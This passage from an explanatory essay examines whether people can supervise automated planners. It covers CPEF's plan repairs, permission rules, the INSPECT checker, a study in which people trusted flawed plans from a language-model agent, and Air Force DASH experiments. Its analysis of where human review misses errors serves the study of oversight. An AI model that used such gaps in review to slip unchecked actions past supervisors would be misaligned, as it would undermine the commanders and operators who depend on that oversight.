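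A preference could also conflict with work already under way. If every vehicle was busy, the original system had no available plan for responding to an emergency, however strongly the supervisor favoured responding. Myers and Morley therefore let agents make plans that first delayed or ended the current task. These plans included cleanup steps, which CPEF's repairs had not modelled. For example, a truck that had collected supplies might need to leave them at a local depot before going to the emergency.

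An agent considered such an interruption only if a preference recommended it, the new task had at least as high a priority, and the current task was not nearly finished. Myers and Morley also considered having the agent ask the supervisor each time, but expected frequent conflicts to make this a burden. They preferred to write policies for the clear cases and refer only the rest to a person, but had not yet built this. Neither paper reports testing how well supervisors wrote rules or answered requests.

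### What happens when nobody is asked

The army assistant did not change the plan, so a missed alert left the old plan in force and the officer unaware of a problem. Under Myers and Morley's permission rules, by contrast, an agent went ahead without asking if it had no reason to ask.

The value of an alert depends on the program's estimate of what matters and what the person already knows. If the estimate is wrong, the program withholds a message and the person has no sign of it. Lowering the thresholds reduces this risk but brings back the excess alerts the method was meant to prevent.

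A permission rule is more predictable than an alert, because the supervisor can read it beforehand and know when the agent will ask. It also blocks the action until the supervisor answers. But it protects only against actions that the supervisor foresaw and that the engineers' labels can describe. A broad rule, such as requiring permission to postpone any task, would catch more cases, but the agent could then send the supervisor a request every few minutes, even when they were busy.

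Rules also need to cover times when the supervisor can't answer. The rule about staging bases applies only during radio contact, so an agent that loses contact chooses the location itself. This keeps the work moving but removes the supervisor's control when they can least see what the agent is doing. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* proposes a more flexible arrangement, in which the agent follows a prepared sequence for passing a decision to a person and taking it back. The sequence can also change the agent's commitments to others, for example by postponing a joint activity to give the person more time to answer.

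Wilkins and colleagues regarded the permission framework as complementary to their work. A combined system could use rules to decide which actions must wait for approval, and the value of an alert to decide how prominently to display each request. Similarly, Anthropic's *Permission policies* now let a developer of AI agents require approval for every use of a tool or have the server evaluate each use and run it, deny it or pause for approval.

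Adding permission rules to CPEF would have required a further step, because Myers and Morley's agents checked one stored plan at a time, while SIPE-2 could replace many missions in a single repair. To enforce a rule against cancelling missions after takeoff, CPEF would have had to compare the old and new plans, find every cancelled mission and check whether its crew had taken off before loading the repair.

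## Can a person judge a plan that keeps changing?

A rule that makes a program wait for a person's permission protects the plan only if the person can tell a good revision from a bad one in the time available. CPEF's displays would have made this difficult for an officer, and experiments with newer systems suggest that people often misjudge even plans that are much easier to read.

### What a CPEF user could see

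Myers reproduces a window that logged SIPE-2's work as it repaired the plan to protect the carrier Kennedy. One entry lists a goal to copy into the plan: "DEFEND-THREAT-AXIS LOCRIBLA STRIKE-THREAT DALTERIA-AIRBASE D+0 DAYTIME LOW". An officer could learn to read this as defending Locribla against air strikes from Dalteria airbase by day. Other parts require knowledge of the planner. For example, the word "phantomizes" refers to goals that SIPE-2 can treat as already achieved. Some lines run off the edge of the window.

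In the printed log, the goal of defending the Kennedy appears only after eight goals for other places. The lines below it give counts of levels and alternatives. For example, they show four alternatives at the second level but don't name them. The log ends with a message that SIPE-2 has solved the problem. The fighter patrol, the change that crews would have to carry out, does not appear in the log.

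The user could also look at a "bird's-eye view", a low-resolution graph of the whole plan that showed tasks as tiny boxes in four main clusters, two for defence and two for offence. A missing cluster would be obvious, but an added patrol would be just one more box among thousands. Clicking on a node opened a window with its details, but the user first had to know which node to click. The demonstration instructions mention no display that highlights what a repair has changed.

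Without such a display, a careful reviewer would have had to read the plan itself. The June 1998 version had about 2,200 nodes, so reading it at ten seconds per node would take just over six hours. CPEF's repairs took one to several minutes.

CPEF linked advice to the tasks it affected, and these links could have helped a little. After the failed breach, a user could presumably have used them to find the new missions over Rockatoon. They would not have helped with the Kennedy repair, which an intelligence report had triggered, or with finding missions that a repair had removed.

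### INSPECT, a program that looked for flaws

Reviewers could have had help from INSPECT, a University of Southern California program that checked air campaign plans officers had written by hand. In *INSPECT*, Valente, Gil and Swartout describe designing it with Air Force planners from the Pentagon's Checkmate group. The researchers offered the planners six possible jobs for the program and expected them to choose the job of setting priorities among targets.

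The planners chose to have INSPECT check plans for consistency. They doubted that anyone could explain how to rank targets, and thought that enforcing doctrine could become unmanageable. Checking a plan against the rules of engagement would have required information that was not readily available online. The developers later added checks for completeness and rough feasibility. INSPECT therefore covered the part of reviewing that experts could explain, which may not be the most important part.

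It looked for flaws such as these:

| Flaw | What it means |
|---|---|
| Objective with no parent or no child | The objective serves no higher purpose, or nobody has said how to achieve it |
| Missing basic objective | The plan has nothing for an essential such as protecting the force |
| Too many parents | The objectives above may be too general, or the links may really express priority |
| Contradictory timing | The required order of two or more objectives is impossible |
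| No adequate aircraft | None of the available aircraft suits the type of mission |
| Incoherent breakdown | A sub-objective is broader than the objective it is meant to serve |

INSPECT listed the problems it found under the headings "warning", "caution" and "note", which are familiar to pilots. It explained each problem and suggested fixes. The planners had asked for suggestions rather than verdicts so that users would still think about alternatives.

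The planners had suggested these checks because they expected beginners to make such mistakes. But according to Valente and colleagues, INSPECT also found unintentional errors in every plan the planners wrote themselves. These experts knew the method well and were checking their own work, so an officer with a few minutes to review a program's revision would probably miss such errors too.

This is the developers' own report, not a controlled test. They do not state how many plans INSPECT checked, how serious the errors were, how often it raised false alarms, or whether the corrected plans were better. *Research in Planning*, the Knowledge Capture and Discovery research group's summary of its work, lists demonstrations of INSPECT in June 1996 and January 1997 and at an Air Force exercise in 1998, but demonstrations do not provide this information.

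INSPECT would have helped less with CPEF's repairs than with handwritten plans. SIPE-2 built plans by breaking tasks into subtasks, so its plans should rarely have contained a task without a parent. The check for suitable aircraft would have been more useful, because CPEF's operators left out detailed resource requirements. But INSPECT examined one plan at a time, so it could have reported a flaw in a repaired plan without showing whether the repair had caused it. It also had no check for changes that looked sound but that a commander would reject.

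### People who checked an agent's plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested people's judgement directly. The researchers used a language-model agent, a program in which a large language model plans a task and calls on other software to carry it out. The final sample was 248 people from an online work platform, each of whom did six everyday tasks in a simulation. The researchers divided them into four groups by whether they could edit the agent's plan and whether they could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out.

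The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and asked participants whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. The table gives the answers from the two groups that could not edit the plan, as a range where the groups differed. The last column is for the group that left everything to the agent.

| Task | Plan's rating | Participants who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes with the agent alone |
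|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 2 | 80–89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | 3 | 79–89% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90–97% | 44% |
| Change some alarms | 5 | 94–97% | 95% |
| Book return flights | 5 | 84–87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, these participants trusted the three flawed plans as often as the three sound ones (87% of the time), so their approval was almost no help in judging a plan's quality.

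A low rating did not always mean failure. The credit card plan usually worked, so trusting it was often reasonable. The currency plan is the clearest case of misplaced trust. It put both exchanges into one step, but the agent performed only one action per step, so it always missed an exchange. At least 80% of participants trusted the plan, even though the tutorial had explained this rule.

Letting people edit plans did not reliably improve them. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but the average rating fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Their edits slightly improved the currency plan but worsened the television plan and all three plans that were already sound.

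Checking each action helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Among people who had not edited the plan, the share of correct outcomes rose from 6% to 23% when they could correct the agent's choices. Across all six tasks, the group that could both edit plans and check actions got 56% right, compared with 54% for the agent alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Taking part in both stages also required more mental effort.

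He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones, and their participants had little to lose by approving a bad plan. Air planners would know their subject better and have much stronger reasons to be careful. But they would face far longer plans, whereas the participants reviewed a short plan in plain English once, before anything had changed. Experience with similar software may not help much either, since participants who reported more experience with automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had succeeded (a correlation of −0.195).

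### Options that arrive faster than people can read them

The US Air Force has run experiments in a setting closer to CPEF's. In each Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams work for about two weeks alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft during operations, and build tools to help them. In the first, in 2025, ExecutiveGov (2025) reports that crews handled a combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes. The crews may therefore have improved partly through practice. Later experiments produced these results:

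| Experiment | Task | People without the new tools | With the new tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Plan courses of action | About 19 minutes; 48% of options valid | Up to 90% faster; 97% valid for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Combine three planning functions | 1 tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 taskings in about the same time |

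Accounts of DASH-2 differ on how good the machine's options were. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes their accuracy as "on par with human performance". But Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that some options were not viable. He described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts Claude's caution with an enthusiastic Air Force press release from a few days earlier. Both accounts could be true if people were also making many errors, but a hurried reviewer is likely to miss subtle errors.

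The number of options is also a problem. Two of the software teams in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need nearly 17 hours to review one team's output. In practice, a program would have to choose a few for the person to see, and the person's approval would then depend on that selection.

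In DASH-3, the most striking comparison between people and software, the conditions favoured the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately gave operators unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure. One participant had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Operators also had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, while the developers of the best tool had reformatted all of it for their software. The 97% figure is for that tool only, one of several.

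More importantly for human review, the published figure describes the machine's recommendations before anyone had approved or rejected them. In the Air Force account *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that operators' trust grew during DASH-3 and quotes one who called some outputs "about 80% solutions". Henley does not report how many faulty options the operators caught or how many sound ones they rejected.

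The same gap remains in 2026. In MASH, the experiment that combined several earlier tools, operators were asked to look for weaknesses in the software's reasoning. The figure of five or six taskings in the time of one comes from a single captain quoted by Henley (2026) in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, with no error rate. Linking the tools could make review harder, because a mistake about what can be done to a target may affect the choice of weapon and then the whole course of action. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that researchers measured operators' workload in a later DASH, but gives no figures.

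### Approve every revision, or only the large ones?

One position is that a person should approve each revision, because otherwise control passes to the program. Much of the argument for this comes from *On the Role of Humans in Enterprise Control Systems*, in which Valente, Blythe and colleagues say that people understand a problem's context more broadly than programs do and can notice when their knowledge of a process no longer holds. They add that people are reluctant to give up important decisions without knowing why the program chose as it did, especially when lives are at stake. Claude similarly concluded from DASH-2 that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the options and make the decision.

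The opposing view is that people who must approve revisions often will start to do so as a matter of routine, so they should review fewer, larger decisions. SRI's designers had a similar concern when they weighed the value of an alert against the disruption it would cause.

The results of He and colleagues are evidence against relying on approval, but not evidence that repetition makes people careless. Participants were ready to trust flawed plans within a session of about half an hour, so long habit can't be the explanation. The growing trust in DASH-3 might have been complacency or a reasonable response to good tools. To find out, the Air Force could plant faulty options at the beginning and end of an experiment and compare how many the operators caught each time.

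Even without the effect of habit, reviewing every revision becomes less useful as the software improves. In the DASH experiments, 70% of the options from one DASH-2 tool were valid, as were 97% of those from the best DASH-3 tool. Suppose a reviewer spots half of all faulty options and wrongly rejects one sound option in ten (both rates are invented). Out of 100 options, the reviewer would catch 15 faulty ones and reject 7 sound ones with the first tool, but catch only one or two faulty ones and reject about 10 sound ones with the second.

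| Valid options per 100 | Faulty options caught | Faulty options approved | Sound options rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | 15 | 7 |
| 97 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 9.7 |

With the better tool, the reviewer rejects about six and a half sound options for every faulty one. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, checking everything is worthwhile only if approving a faulty option does more than six and a half times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. Approving an attack on the wrong building easily exceeds that ratio, but approving a poor choice of tanker slot might not. This favours requiring approval based on how much harm a revision could do, rather than for every revision or only for those that change many tasks.

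Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the DASH experiments, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that a human "in the loop" helps to create the decision, while a human "on the loop" receives recommendations that the computer has already sorted and prioritised, and makes some final choices. The second role involves fewer decisions, but not necessarily better ones, because the person may never see a good option that the computer ranked too low.

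Participants in the 2025 study by He and colleagues made sound plans worse by editing individual steps, which required them to know the agent's rules. When CPEF repaired the plan after the failed breach, the user instead chose a general direction and could draw on knowledge the program lacked. Nobody has shown that officers would make that choice well, but it avoids the kind of editing that went wrong in the study.

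People can also decide in advance what a program should look for. Valente and colleagues tried this at Fort Leavenworth with a tool that let officers add new checks to a program for critiquing army plans. After a day's training, four officers each attempted four checks, two with the tool and two without. With the tool, they completed more checks, worked faster and made fewer errors. A fifth officer, who had no programming experience and had seen only a 45-minute demonstration, added two checks. Five people are too few to establish much, and the trial did not measure whether the new checks caught flaws. Still, if officers can write a check for cancelled missions, they do not have to search for them in every repair themselves.

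### From rule-based planners to language models

A reviewer has limited time and attention no matter what kind of program produced the plan, but other lessons from the 1990s depend on how the planning programs of that decade worked.

SIPE-2's record of why it had chosen a step came from the search that produced the plan, so a reviewer of a CPEF plan could use the recorded dependencies to trace the effects of a change. A language model can also give a reason for a step, but it generates that reason as further text, which may not match what led it to the step. A reviewer of its plan would first need an independent way to establish what depends on what.

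A person reviewing a language model's plan also has to look for different errors. SIPE-2's repairs were correct according to its model, so a reviewer mainly had to check whether that model fitted the real situation. A language model's plan may misjudge the situation too, but it may also omit a requirement or put steps in an impossible order. Automatic consistency checks like INSPECT's would therefore be more useful than they were for SIPE-2, but harder to apply. INSPECT worked because its developers had persuaded planners to express objectives in a restricted grammar with fewer than 30 verbs. A plan in ordinary prose would have to be translated into a similar form, and the translation could introduce errors.

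CPEF's planning operators also limited what a repair could contain, and officers could in principle have read every operator before a campaign. Developers can restrict a language-model agent to a fixed list of actions, as He and colleagues did, but the model can still combine those actions in ways that nobody has reviewed. It may also produce a different plan if given the same problem again, so approving one response is a weaker reason to trust the next.

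The DASH results don't show how much these differences matter. Published accounts mention large language models as one source of risk, but the Air Force has not identified the companies or explained how each tool worked, so the 97% figure can't be credited to language models in particular.

One clear advantage of plans from language models is that reviewers can read them. An officer would need training to follow SIPE-2's log, while anyone can follow a numbered list in plain English. But work by He and colleagues suggests that this may also be a risk, because people can trust a plausible plan even when it is wrong. An officer baffled by SIPE-2's log would at least have known that they had not understood the repair.
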